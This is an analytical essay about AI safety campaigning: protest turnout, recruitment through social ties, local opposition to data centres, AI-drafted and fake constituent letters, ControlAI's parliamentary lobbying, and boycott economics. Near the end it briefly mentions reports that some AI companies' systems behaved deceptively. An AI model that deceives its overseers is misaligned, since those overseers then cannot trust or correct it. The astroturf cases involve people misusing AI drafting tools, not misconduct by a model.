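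Every protest that drew hundreds of people was on a Saturday. The two San Francisco rallies that drew about two dozen people were on a Thursday morning and a Tuesday. The September rally outside the conference was far smaller than the July march, even though news about AI danger was at its height and PauseAI was gaining tens of thousands of sign-ups in Britain. Having to miss work seems to have reduced turnout more than the extra attention increased it, although organisers may also have spent longer promoting the Saturday marches.

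The table also offers little support for the popular idea that a broader message brings out more people. Alex McCoy, who works on coalitions at the advocacy group Humans First, argued in Transformer that talk of extinction among wealthy technology workers would never get hundreds of people to a protest. Within months, Stop the AI Race drew hundreds in San Francisco with a narrow demand, and PauseAI drew hundreds in London. Pull the Plug's march against a long list of harms also drew hundreds. McCoy may still be right about crowds of tens of thousands, which no AI march has come near. In the same article, the commentator Anton Leicht worries that a movement about everything would drop extinction risk, the issue safety campaigners care about most. Campaigners who broaden their message would be taking that chance without much evidence from turnout so far that it brings bigger crowds.

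### Two per cent of what?

The higher figure for 21 November, 1,000, is equivalent to 2% of ControlAI's roughly 50,000 British mailing-list subscribers. A critic would be misusing this percentage to say that 98% of supporters are slacktivists, and so would an organiser who replied that it is eight times the share of Save Darfur members who donated.

PauseAI organised the march but ControlAI built the list, so many of the marchers may never have subscribed to it. If 300 of the 1,000 marchers had, then 0.6% of subscribers marched. If the crowd was only 400 and the same proportion had subscribed, the rate falls to 0.24%, which happens to match the Save Darfur figure. If the estimate of 1,000 marchers is right, the crude 2% is therefore an upper limit on the share of the list that came that day.

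Other problems make the ratio too low. The list contains everyone who has subscribed over several years, including people in Aberdeen and people who no longer open the emails, while the march lasted one afternoon. Suppose that 2% of subscribers come to each of five marches. The share of the list that has ever marched could be anywhere from 2%, if the same people come every time, to 10%, if different people come each time. Those would be very different movements, but the ratio from any single march would be 2% in both cases.

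The ratio also falls when a campaign attracts attention. If alarming news doubles a mailing list in a week, the next march would need twice as many people to keep the ratio the same. New subscribers are probably less committed than those who joined before the subject was in the news, but the ratio would fall even if they were equally committed and hadn't yet had time to act.

Campaigns could calculate a real conversion rate fairly easily, because they take online registrations for their marches. PauseAI could identify everyone who joined its list in one week of September 2026 and lives within two hours of London, then count how many came to at least one event by the following summer. It would need to check attendance on the day. The result would show how many people both joined the list and attended an event, but not whether joining had changed their behaviour.

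### How marchers came to be there

The best account of recruitment comes from the speaker at the San Francisco march in March. Organisers had worked hard on flyers and promotion, but "virtually everyone was there because they had a personal connection" to someone else attending. The speaker compared it to drawing a crowd for your band at a local bar, where posters bring in few strangers and the early audience is friends and friends of friends.

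Research on Freedom Summer and on European demonstrations would lead us to expect this. But it is weaker evidence than it seems that friendship brought people out, because the people in the San Francisco area who worry about advanced AI mostly know each other. To use invented figures, suppose there are 2,000 of them, each knows 100 of the others, and 150 go to a march for reasons unconnected with friendship. The average person in the community would then know seven or eight marchers, and only about one in 2,000 would know none. Virtually everyone would therefore have a personal connection to a marcher, whether they marched or stayed at home.

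Many of these people had not come to PauseAI's earlier protests. They already had friends who worried about AI then, and their own beliefs were probably much the same, so something else must have changed. The speaker guessed that it was timing and branding. McAdam and Paulsen's conditions suggest a more specific account of how branding could have mattered. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US thought that people who understand the issue tend to dislike protesting, and a new group with a carefully conditional demand may have made marching look like something they do. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and is president of a research institute that had long preferred to work out of public view, spoke at the march. For the book's readers, his appearance was probably a better endorsement than a friend's.

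The invitation *You should come to the AI protest*, posted on a forum for effective altruists, used both kinds of appeal. It discussed doubts about protesting that its author had also felt, and stressed that the event was legal and would have a police escort throughout. It also promised that "all of your coolest friends will be there", which is close to the appeal an organizer would choose based on the Hong Kong experiment on crowd sizes.

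A community this close-knit can fill a first march fairly easily but will struggle to fill a much bigger one. Transformer described the crowd in March as mostly men, nearly all white, and small enough to fit into a couple of train carriages. If each marcher brings a friend from the same circle, the organisers will soon run out of new people to recruit. Granovetter described the same problem in Boston's West End, where residents had plenty of strong ties but hardly any that led outside their own circles.

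The London marches drew on more separate groups. At the February march, Transformer's reporter met three picture-book authors and illustrators who had come together, one of whom had spent six hours making a flag. The attendees the reporter asked about that week's biggest AI story, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, had not been following it, so they evidently did not keep up closely with AI policy. For the December march, 35 people came by coach from north Devon, where they were already campaigning together against a data centre. In *March Against The Machines* (2026), the environmental group Green Christian invited its members to register with Pull the Plug and then email a named organiser to say they were coming. The email means that somebody they may know will notice if they don't turn up.

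Sociologists call it bloc recruitment when an existing group joins a protest together. Its members already know each other, so the organisers don't have to create those friendships. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* encouraged this by asking supporters to get their friends together and book a bus, and by holding a placard-making evening with free food a few days before the march. The climate movement shows how large such protests can get. About 50,000 people from 280 organisations marched in Stockholm in August 2026, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Titusener i klimademonstrasjon i Stockholm*, an average of about 180 people per organisation. By this standard, the 800 people PauseAI's Swedish branch may have gathered was a good result for one group, and AI campaigns mainly lack other organisations to march with them.

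Some people do come for the argument alone. Sloan marched in July because the demand was clear and he thought companies could meet it, and because he had been thinking about language models for ten years. He doesn't mention anyone asking him to come. He is a professional writer, so he isn't a typical recruit, but in Eckles and colleagues' model a few such people are enough. The first British protest may be another case. If Miller was a stranger who answered a public call, the London branch began with one person acting on a single contact. If he and Alistair Stewart were already friends, its start looks more like Freedom Summer on a very small scale.

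A survey of marchers at AI safety protests would settle much of this, but nobody seems to have published one. Researchers usually hand questionnaires to people at regular intervals throughout a crowd, so that interviewers don't just approach those who look friendly. A dozen volunteers could do this in an afternoon. The useful questions are who came with whom, who asked them, whether they had signed anything first and whether they had marched before. The campaign would have to put the same questions to people on its mailing list who stayed at home, to avoid the problem with the speaker's account.

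### Growth and repetition

London's protests grew from two people in 2023 to a few dozen in June 2025 and about 300 the following February. Two reports of the protest that November put turnout at several hundred and 1,000. *One year of PauseAI UK* imagines protests continuing to double every seven months, and one reader calculated that February's 300 should become 600 by October. The same calculation gives about 700 for 21 November, which falls between the two reports. The prediction has held up so far, but the reports are so vague that only a collapse in turnout would have refuted it. At the same pace, a march of a million people would come nearly seven years after the February one.

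This growth counts against slacktivism in the sense that token support leads to nothing. Token support and turnout rose together, whereas a strong substitution effect would have made the march smaller after the surge of sign-ups in September. But the same frightening news could have increased both, and perhaps twice as many people would have marched if they hadn't been able to sign up online first. The growth also doesn't show that the conversion rate is high. PauseAI UK gained tens of thousands of names in September and had at most 1,000 marchers in November, so most of the new recruits didn't march.

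Repeated marches are better evidence that the campaigns have lasted than that individual supporters have stayed. Suppose 300 people marched in February and 700 in November. The November crowd could include 250 of the original marchers or only 20. If it were only 20, the campaign would be losing nearly everyone it recruited and would depend on a constant supply of alarming news. Miller has stayed since the day he doubled the size of the protest, but organisers are the people most likely to stay in any movement.

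The two London marches in the winter of 2026 are a little more informative because they took place only two weeks apart. Each drew hundreds of people. If mostly the same people attended both, several hundred Londoners gave up two Saturdays in three weeks, which is hard to call slacktivism. If the crowds were different, about twice as many people were willing to march about AI as attended either one. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but in every case two marches are a better result than a single march of the same size.

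Attendance in San Francisco grew less steadily. Its protests grew between March and July, then shrank to two dozen people in September and October. The later protests fell on working days, so the drop doesn't show that the movement there had faded, but it does suggest that most of July's marchers will give up a free afternoon and not much more. Joining an AI march takes much less commitment than giving up a summer, as McAdam's volunteers did, so even steady growth in attendance wouldn't show that campaigners could ask for anything harder, such as weekly organising work or civil disobedience.

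### Neighbours against data centres

People trying to stop particular data centres have had more victories than any other opponents of AI. Data Center Watch, a research project of the security company 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition blocked $18 billion of American data centre projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. In the following three months, it counted $98 billion blocked or delayed. The news site Heatmap counted at least 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024.

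The dollar figures are developers' own investment plans, so a few enormous projects dominate them, and delayed projects may still go ahead. Developers also have other reasons to cancel, such as years-long waits for a grid connection. Still, no campaign for a pause can match 25 cancellations in one year.

Local campaigns against data centres used old-fashioned methods. In Franklin Township, on the edge of Indianapolis, residents put up yard signs and packed public meetings to oppose a Google data centre on about 470 acres. Google needed the council to rezone the land, but withdrew its application shortly before the vote in September 2025. In Tucson, Arizona, a coalition of residents fought a large project that needed the city to annex the site and supply it with water, and the council unanimously rejected it in August 2025. That month, in a case brought by a homeowners' association and other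 plaintiffs, a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for a vast complex of data centres beside the Manassas battlefield because the county had not properly notified the public of its hearings.

A developer can't build a data centre until a public body approves it, whether through rezoning, annexation, a water agreement or, in Britain, planning permission. None of these groups therefore had to persuade a company that data centres are bad. Opponents know who will decide, when the vote is and often where the councillors live. They can also win on a technicality, as in Virginia, without changing anybody's opinion.

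British opposition to data centres was growing in 2026. The environmental charity Global Action Plan coordinated several demonstrations against them over the weekend of the February march. The Devon campaigners who came to London in December oppose a data centre and battery store that the company XLinks plans near Great Torrington. One of them, a farmer and local councillor, told Socialist Worker that she feared for the water supply after a severe drought, although XLinks has promised a closed system that won't drain local supplies. Murden reports another campaigner's claim that hundreds of people had joined public meetings. Great Torrington has about 6,000 inhabitants, so even 300 people would equal one in twenty.

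### Ties, stakes and who decides

People in a small town meet at school gates, in churches and in shops, and any two of them probably share several acquaintances. On Centola and Macy's model, these overlapping ties are ideal for spreading a complex contagion. A supporter of the local campaign will soon come across three or four more, while someone in London who signed a statement about superintelligence may never knowingly meet another signatory. Data centre campaigns may succeed because of their dense local ties, but the model alone does not establish this.

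Two other explanations fit the same facts. Neighbours have a direct material stake, since they will live with the noise, the demand for water and any fall in house prices. Their decision-maker is also nearby, a local council that a few hundred angry voters could remove. AI safety marches have neither advantage, so a simple comparison between the two movements can't show which of the three differences matters.

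Granovetter's West End is a slightly useful comparison. Its residents were about to lose their homes, a larger stake than a noisy building down the road, and their own city government was making the decision, yet they failed to organise. A stake and a nearby decision-maker therefore weren't enough there. Granovetter's admittedly speculative explanation emphasised clubs and workplaces more than closeness, which fits the role a homeowners' association played in Virginia.

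I think whether a campaign wins depends most on who makes the decision. The opponents of a data centre at the old Truman Brewery in Brick Lane, east London, had an established campaign group, Nijjor Manush, and the local council on their side. According to the group's speaker at the December march, the housing minister, Angela Rayner, disregarded both and pushed the scheme through. In Tucson, the developer carried on with its plans outside the city's jurisdiction after losing the vote. In both cases the neighbours' ties and their stake stayed the same, but the decision no longer lay with a body they could influence.

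Turnout is harder to explain. The Devon campaign had hundreds at its local meetings and 35 on the coach to London, so perhaps a tenth of its active supporters made the trip. Supporters had the same friends and the same stake in both events, but the London trip took a day rather than an evening, and a march past government offices was much less likely to affect the planning decision. This suggests that dense ties have a limited effect on whether people act when the act takes a lot of time and its effect is uncertain. Still, 35 people from one rural campaign is a remarkable number for a march of a few hundred, and an email to 35 scattered strangers in Devon seems very unlikely to have filled that coach.

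"Material stake" also explains less than it seems to. Many of PauseAI's supporters believe that AI may kill them and their children, so if the size of the stake determined turnout, they would protest far more than people worried about house prices. A neighbour's stake is smaller, but it is close, visible and fairly certain, and above all a few hundred people can plausibly do something about it. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that the task was less to persuade people that superintelligence is bad than to persuade them "that they can make a difference". Neighbours can already see this when a planning meeting ends in a vote.

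Comparing towns could separate these explanations better. Researchers could take a set of similar data centre proposals, count the clubs, churches and residents' associations in each place before the announcement, and see whether opposition formed faster in places with more of these groups. They would have to include towns where nobody objected, which counts of local opposition usually leave out because there was no campaign to report. If those towns had as many such groups as the towns that objected, the case for dense ties would be much weaker.

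## Messages to lawmakers, and what changes when AI writes them

A member of parliament who receives 300 emails about superintelligence can't easily tell whether the senders spent an hour each or ten seconds. Attendance at a meeting is clearer evidence of effort, because a councillor who sees 300 people at a planning meeting knows that each of them gave up an evening to be there. Language models make low-effort emails easier to produce and harder to recognise.

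### Why effort makes a letter informative

Lawmakers want to know how many of their constituents care strongly about an issue. They can't see this directly, so they treat letters as evidence. Letters are good evidence only to the extent that people who care strongly send them more often than people who don't.

Take an invented district of 10,000 adults, 10% of whom care strongly about AI. Writing takes an hour, so only 5% of those who care write, along with 0.1% of everyone else. The lawmaker gets 50 letters from the 1,000 people who care and 9 from the other 9,000. The chance that any given letter comes from someone who cares strongly is

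0.10 × 0.05 / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.001) ≈ 85%.

Then a campaign offers a button that drafts and sends a personal-sounding letter. Now 20% of those who care use it, and so do 5% of the rest, who are mildly sympathetic and lose nothing by sending one. The lawmaker gets 200 letters from people who care and 450 from people who don't, so the chance that a given letter comes from someone who cares falls to about 31%. The lawmaker now gets eleven times as much mail, although nobody's opinion has changed. Each letter is still some evidence that its sender cares, since 31% is well above the 10% the lawmaker would have assumed without it.

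The damage comes from the drop in the ratio between the two rates, from 50:1 to 4:1. If the button had raised the rates to 20% and 0.4%, the chance would have stayed at 85%, and the lawmaker would have heard from four times as many people who care. So AI drafting could help if most of the people who take it up already cared but lacked the time or didn't trust their writing. Moses, Neblo and Minozzi (2025), in *Constituent Engagement Survey Results*, surveyed 1,001 American adults for a congressional subcommittee. Of those who had not contacted a member of Congress in the past year, 37% said it was too difficult and 22% said it took too much time. A drafting tool might help both groups, but it would do less for the 41% who thought their member didn't care about people like them.

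A lawmaker who knew the exact rates could still work out from the total how many people care. But one-click letters also make the total less sensitive to opinion. If the number of people who care doubled to 2,000, the hour-long letters would rise from 59 to 108, an obvious increase. The one-click letters would rise from 650 to 800, and a second reminder from the campaign could easily produce the same increase.

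The worst case is a letter sent in the name of someone who never agreed to it. If the sender picks names without regard to people's views, people who care about the issue are no more likely to be named than people who don't, so the lawmaker's estimate should stay at 10% no matter how many letters arrive.

### How offices treat what they receive

Congressional offices seem to reason roughly this way, without the arithmetic. In his testimony to Congress, *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, Neblo (2025) said that most people who contact these offices use low-effort digital channels, which can make a message seem less authentic or important to staff. Staff also say that personalised messages influence their work. The finding about low-effort channels comes from earlier research. Neblo's new survey was of the public, so it doesn't show how an office would weigh a letter it knew a model had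 written against an ordinary form letter.

Lawmakers' offices may not know when AI wrote a message. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University describe a field experiment they ran in 2020 with GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Students wrote letters for and against positions on six issues, including gun control, policing and taxes. The researchers gave these letters to GPT-3 as examples and had it write more. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 American state legislators and counted the replies.

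The overall reply rate was only 2% lower for AI-written emails than for human-written ones. The rates were practically identical on gun control and health. On education, the AI-written emails got slightly more replies, though the difference could be due to chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, they got about 4% fewer. Some were clumsy, including one from a "Rebecca Johnson" who introduced herself as a single father, which made at least one legislator suspicious. Today's models rarely make that kind of mistake.

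Kreps and Kriner treated a reply as a sign that the office found the email credible. That is reasonable, but an office can reply politely to everybody and ignore everything it reads. The experiment also took place two years before ChatGPT, when few staff had reason to wonder whether a machine had written to them. Offices may be warier now, even though AI writes better letters. The students wrote their emails on instruction, so neither kind came from a constituent who cared. The similar reply rates show that offices could not tell the students' emails from the AI's. They also had no way to check whether the sender was a constituent who cared, which is what a lawmaker wants to know.

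Mass campaigns used to be recognisable by their repeated texts, but a language model can write millions of different ones. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its plan to change the American rules on net neutrality, which stop internet providers from favouring some traffic. One campaign against the rules generated more than 8 million comments, and a single student who supported them generated 7 million with a script. Only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38%, so the manipulation was easy to spot.

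Kreps and Kriner hoped that software could identify machine-written text, and mentioned accuracy of close to 90%. Suppose an office gets 1,000 letters, 200 of them AI-written, and the software is right nine times in ten about both kinds. It flags 180 of the AI-written letters, but also 80 that people wrote themselves. Better software would fix that error, but it still wouldn't show whether a letter expresses a real constituent's concern. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that some American agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have generated. Such a system would block a letter from a farmer who asked a chatbot to tidy up what she wrote about her water supply, and let through a form letter that a lobbyist's intern had typed by hand. Checking that the named sender exists and agreed to the message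 would be more useful.

### Letters from people who never wrote

The best-documented case comes from southern California. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people, voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas heaters and favoured electric ones. Before the vote, the board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten.

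Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had run the campaign through CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility. According to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, staff at the agency noticed that several messages from supposedly different people had come from the same CiviClick address. Another email thanked the agency's director for opposing a rule that the agency had written. Staff then contacted 172 of the named senders. Of the five who answered, two said they had sent the emails and three said they knew nothing about them.

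Three out of five is an alarming share, but the sample is tiny. Even if the five were chosen at random, the true share of senders who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't random, since someone who is surprised to hear about "their" letter may be more likely to reply. The agency said it could not draw a definite conclusion about the whole batch.

AI's role is also uncertain. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation, itself says that it is unclear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's chief executive later denied using it to write these messages, though the company offers clients AI tools for personalising letters. The company said it had contacted more than half a million people. If so, 20,000 genuine emails would be a response rate of at most 4%, which is believable for a well-funded campaign.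 A board member who knew how many people had been contacted would have learned little from the emails except that somebody had paid for a lot of outreach.

It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. People inside the agency told the newspaper that the emails had almost certainly influenced it, and a change of two votes would have reversed the result. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened to take the agency to court if it penalised gas appliances, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules (by Klink's count), and about 250 people joined the meeting to argue for or against them.

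Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, which CiviClick had helped to produce, and found that the constituents named on them didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent the comments against air-quality rules that carried their names. CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) identifies the organiser of the Bay Area campaign as a coalition set up by the Bay Area Council, using another platform that advertises AI. ("Astroturf" means a paid campaign made to look like a grassroots one.) In March 2026, 22 Californian officials asked the state's attorney general to investigate both Californian campaigns, according to a Sierra Club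 press release of the same title (2026). The Sierra Club had supported the heater rules, and its release states as fact that the 20,000 comments were AI-generated, although this is not settled.

By autumn the tactic had reached a dispute over surveillance cameras in Knoxville, Tennessee. In *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI*, Sledge (2026) reports that as people there turned against Flock, which sells the cameras, the company got help from a group that uses AI to rally public support. Critics accused the group of astroturfing.

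The serious wrong in the gas cases is the use of people's names without their consent, which doesn't require AI. AI makes it easy to vary the messages, so a clerk can no longer find the fakes by sorting for duplicates. If lawmakers come to suspect that much of their mail is fake, they will also discount letters from honest campaigns, including sincere ones about superintelligence.

### Whether AI can help people do more than write

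Besides making an easy act easier, AI could help a campaign get people to do harder things. A model can sort thousands of new sign-ups by postcode, find the few who live near an existing group, and draft each of them an invitation that mentions what they wrote on the form. It can also translate a briefing for people who don't read English comfortably, or turn an organiser's notes into a list of people to ring next.

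There is little evidence on whether any of this works. Nobody seems to have published a field experiment from 2025 or 2026 that randomly assigned a campaign's supporters to AI follow-up and then counted who turned up. The closest evidence comes from the Facebook voting experiments, in which the message had no measurable effect without friends' faces. That is discouraging for automatic reminders, which can't draw on friendship however well they are written.

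Using AI to help organisers looks more promising. The kind of organising Han described depends on someone having time to talk to volunteers, and a model that does the paperwork could free up time for that. Neblo recommends something similar for Congress, where AI should be "a subsidy for human attention, not a substitute". But organisers may spend the saved time on something else. AI has reduced the work of sending ten thousand personalised emails far more than the work of having ten conversations over coffee, and a campaign that reports its success by the number of messages sent will be tempted to send more.

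A campaign could test this cheaply by randomly assigning new members to get the usual newsletter, personal follow-up written by a model, or a phone call from a volunteer, and then checking who came to a meeting within three months. If 2% of the newsletter group would come, detecting a rise to 3% in another group takes about 3,800 people per group. PauseAI's British branch gained enough new names in September 2026 to run the experiment several times over.

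### ControlAI's emails and ControlAI's meetings

ControlAI has tried both writing campaigns and face-to-face lobbying, and has published figures for each. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people used the organisation's online tools to send more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers. Treating the number of messages as the number of people would overstate participation about fivefold. An average of about five messages per person is plausible, since an American has two senators and a representative to write to.

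The most detailed account of ControlAI's work in Britain is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, which lgonza and a co-author published on a forum for effective altruists in 2026. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and was founded with help from some of its staff. ControlAI commented on the draft and supplied much of the data, and the post concludes that donors should give it more money. The writers disclose all this and ask for criticism, but their figures are still best read as the campaign's own account of itself.

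According to the post, ControlAI began approaching British politicians in December 2024 with no contacts and about three full-time staff working on it. By 5 May 2026, staff had held more than 160 meetings and 125 politicians had signed the campaign's statement, 93 from the UK Parliament and 32 from the devolved legislatures. About 48.5% of the politicians who did not support the campaign before their meeting went on to sign. Over the same period, UK subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which by the post's account led to roughly 5 to 10 signatures.

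So it took about two meetings to win a signature, or between 1,000 and 2,000 emails. That comparison overstates the advantage of meetings, because most of the work of a cold approach happens before the meeting. Three people working for 16 months put in around 1,000 working days, or about eight days for each of the 125 signatures. If an email takes a supporter five minutes, 1,000 to 2,000 of them take 11 to 22 working days. Meetings still took less time per signature, but the difference is far smaller than the raw ratio, and the campaign didn't have to pay for the supporters' time. However, the three staff also worked on parliamentary debates and an amendment during those months, so not all of the eight days went into winning signatures.

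The emails may also have led to some of the signatures that the post credits to the meetings. If an MP hears from twenty constituents, agrees to see ControlAI because of them and then signs, that signature would count as a success for the meeting. The figure of 5 to 10 covers only signatures that came from emails alone, so it is closer to a minimum. lgonza replies that most of the emails were sent from the second half of 2025 onwards, too late to explain most of the signatures, which is a fair point about the early ones. The 10,000 emails also come to only about 15 for each of the 650 constituencies, far fewer than the 20,000 that reached a single air-quality board.

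Politicians who accept a meeting about extinction risk are presumably more open to the subject than those who decline, so a team that met every politician would convert a smaller share than 48.5%. There was also no control group. News about AI grew steadily more alarming during these 16 months, and some signatories might have backed any respectable statement that reached them. The totals don't quite add up either. If all 160 meetings had been with different politicians who were not yet supporters, a rate of 48.5% would give about 78 signatures. About 40 more must have come from neither meetings nor constituents' emails alone. Some of those people may have signed because colleagues had, which is how Centola and Macy would expect a slightly embarrassing position to spread through a parliament.

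ControlAI could find out most of this without spending much. Before its next round of approaches, it could pick half the remaining constituencies at random, ask subscribers there to write to their MPs, and see whether those MPs accepted more meetings and signed more often than MPs in the other half. It could also choose at random which MPs to approach first, and compare them after six months with those it had not yet approached.

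The post's comparison with eight other British campaigns is only a rough guide. ControlAI gained signatures at a rate of about 94 a year, compared with about 45 for Zero Hour, a small group that promotes a climate and nature bill. But Zero Hour's average covers five and a half years, and any campaign will first sign up the people who are easiest to persuade. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, won the support of 87 MPs in a year, although it had a sympathetic press and a wealthy, well-connected chairman.

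Results from Canada suggest that the method doesn't depend on one talented team in London. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026), a former AI safety scientist, describes single-handedly briefing more than 135 Canadian lawmakers since July 2025. Over 40 Canadian parliamentarians now publicly support ControlAI's statement. Even if all of them had attended a briefing, they would be about 30% of those briefed, well below the British rate but still remarkable for one person.

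A few paid staff, then, can win a good deal of political support without a crowd behind them. Lawmakers may also respond to signs of how much the public cares, but a briefing gives them an argument, which a count of letters does not. ControlAI reports that it often meets lawmakers who had never heard of the danger and who leave the meeting supporting the campaign. If briefings work so well because the argument is new to lawmakers, they should work less well once every MP has heard it and the parties have taken sides. Constituents' letters would then matter more, even though AI has made them easier to dismiss.

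### What politicians' signatures lead to

Politicians can be slacktivists too. In the statement, the 125 signatories warn that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and call on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. They do not call for a ban. An MP who signs may get some teasing from colleagues, but signing doesn't commit anyone to vote a particular way.

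Some have since gone further. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, working with ControlAI, tabled an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. In September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright, with criminal penalties. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). If all of them had been among the 93 Westminster signatories in May, about three quarters of that group would have moved to the harder demand. Some were probably new supporters, so the true share is lower, but it is far above anything the petitions and mailing lists have achieved.

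In Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, another of lgonza's comparisons, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs from 2005 onwards to demand a climate law, and over 100 organisations joined in. A bill appeared in the government's programme within 18 months, and parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Nobody can say how much of that was due to the letters. The campaign also had 120 to 150 staff, and the public already accepted that climate change was a problem. ControlAI, which has campaigned without mass participation, has not yet secured a law.

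Backbenchers' bills very rarely become law unless the government gives them time and support, and this government has refused. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were instead exploring narrower measures against threats to national security. Sobel argues that the bill is valuable because it would compel the government to reckon with the danger. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that a month later ministers still could not agree on how far any rules should go or which risks to address.

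On 30 November Burnham warned a parliamentary committee that a "dangerous tipping point" was near and urged an international agreement to keep people in charge of AI (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). ControlAI could fairly claim to have made such language more respectable in Westminster. But throughout the summer, AI companies and the government's AI Security Institute had disclosed how deceptively some of the companies' systems had behaved. A prime minister might have said the same after reading those reports, regardless of who had signed what.

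## How online pressure moves AI companies

Campaigners who want an AI company to change course can go through parliament or try to cost the company money. The second route takes much less effort from supporters. Someone can cancel a $20-a-month subscription at home without joining a march, and the company will notice the lost revenue if enough people do the same.

The Greensboro sit-ins, Gladwell's opening example, worked partly this way because they drove regular customers away from the Woolworth's lunch counter. A Woolworth's manager reported that the protests had cost the store about $200,000 and that the year's profits had halved. Woolworth's and other stores eventually agreed to integrate. Close friendships may explain why the students kept coming back, but the managers were responding to lost sales. People had to occupy the stools to cause those losses, whereas customers can boycott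 an app from anywhere.

### Disruption cost and concession cost

*Local Struggles* (Luders, 2012), a set of case studies of the civil rights movement, looked at what the movement's targets expected to lose. A company's disruption cost is what it expects to lose, such as sales or reputation, if the campaign against it continues. Its concession cost is what it expects to lose by meeting the campaign's demands.

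Turner and De Fazio's *Vacillators or Resisters?* sets out the four responses Luders predicted. A target concedes if the cost of disruption is high and the cost of conceding is low, and resists if the reverse is true. If both costs are high, it wavers between token concessions, negotiation and repression. If both are low, it follows local custom. For companies, people often shorten this to a rule that a firm yields when the disruption cost exceeds the concession cost. This rule is cruder than Luders's scheme but easy to calculate.

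A boycott's success can depend on how much its demand would cost the company, even if the supporters, their friendships and their willingness to march stay the same. A hypothetical company sells a chatbot to 40 million subscribers at $20 a month and expects to lose 200,000 of them for a year in a boycott, which would cost it $48 million. If the boycotters want an old version of the chatbot back, and running it would cost $5 million, the company saves money by agreeing. If they want it to withdraw its main product for six months, it would lose $4.8 billion in subscriptions alone, a hundred times the cost of the boycott. Agreeing would then save money only if more than 20 million people, over half of its subscribers, cancelled for a year.

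The company should count only the losses that conceding would prevent. If just one in twenty of the people who left would come back, restoring the old version would save $2.4 million, which is less than it would cost.

People in charge don't always weigh costs this way. Turner and De Fazio applied the scheme to Northern Ireland in 1968, when civil rights marchers demanded fair housing and equal votes in local elections. William Craig, the home affairs minister, faced high costs whether he conceded or resisted, so under the scheme he should have wavered. Instead he opposed the movement throughout, and continued to do so for years after losing his post. Turner and De Fazio concluded that the model must also include ideological and emotional costs. These could be large for an AI company. A chief executive who thinks the world is safer if his company builds the most advanced systems first would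 see a pause as much worse than lost revenue.

The Northern Irish government as a whole was more flexible than Craig. In November 1968 it offered housing reforms and an ombudsman, but not universal suffrage in local elections. Moderate civil rights groups called a truce, while a student group, People's Democracy, planned another march. A partial concession can therefore reduce disruption by splitting the campaign, which gives a company a good reason to grant whichever demand is easiest to meet.

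### Boycotts and petitions in other industries

Brayden King, who has done much of the research on boycotts, argued in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) that a boycott threatens a company's intangible resources as well as its tangible ones, and that the threat is largely indirect, through the media. King (2011) later distinguished disruption through the market from disruption through the media.

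That later research covered 133 boycotts between 1990 and 2005 reported in at least one of five national newspapers. According to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), they targeted 177 companies, and about 25% produced a concession. A target's share price fell by an average of 0.5% after the announcement, and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage if the boycott continued. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King says the typical boycott hardly affects sales, and that media attention predicts success better than the number of signatures or participating consumers.

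Campaigners should expect a success rate below one in four, because these boycotts had all been covered by national newspapers and most boycotts never are. Daily coverage of a boycott usually repeats the details of the scandal that provoked it, so the scandal may have caused some of the fall in share prices.

Investors also seem to react to protests without a boycott. Between 1962 and 1990, the *New York Times* reported 342 protests against American companies whose daily share prices are available. To isolate the effect of a protest, researchers first estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market. The "abnormal return" on a given day is then

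abnormal return = *R* − (*a* + *b* × *R*ₘ),

where *R* is the return on the company's shares, *R*ₘ is the return on the market, and *a* and *b* describe the usual relation between them. If a company's shares normally match the market, and they rise by 1% on a day when the market rises by 2%, the abnormal return is −1%.

Abnormal returns added up to an average of −1.03% from 20 days before these protests to five days after. Without the 68 protests that coincided with other big company news, such as layoffs or lawsuits, the average fall was 0.40%, which is only just distinguishable from chance.

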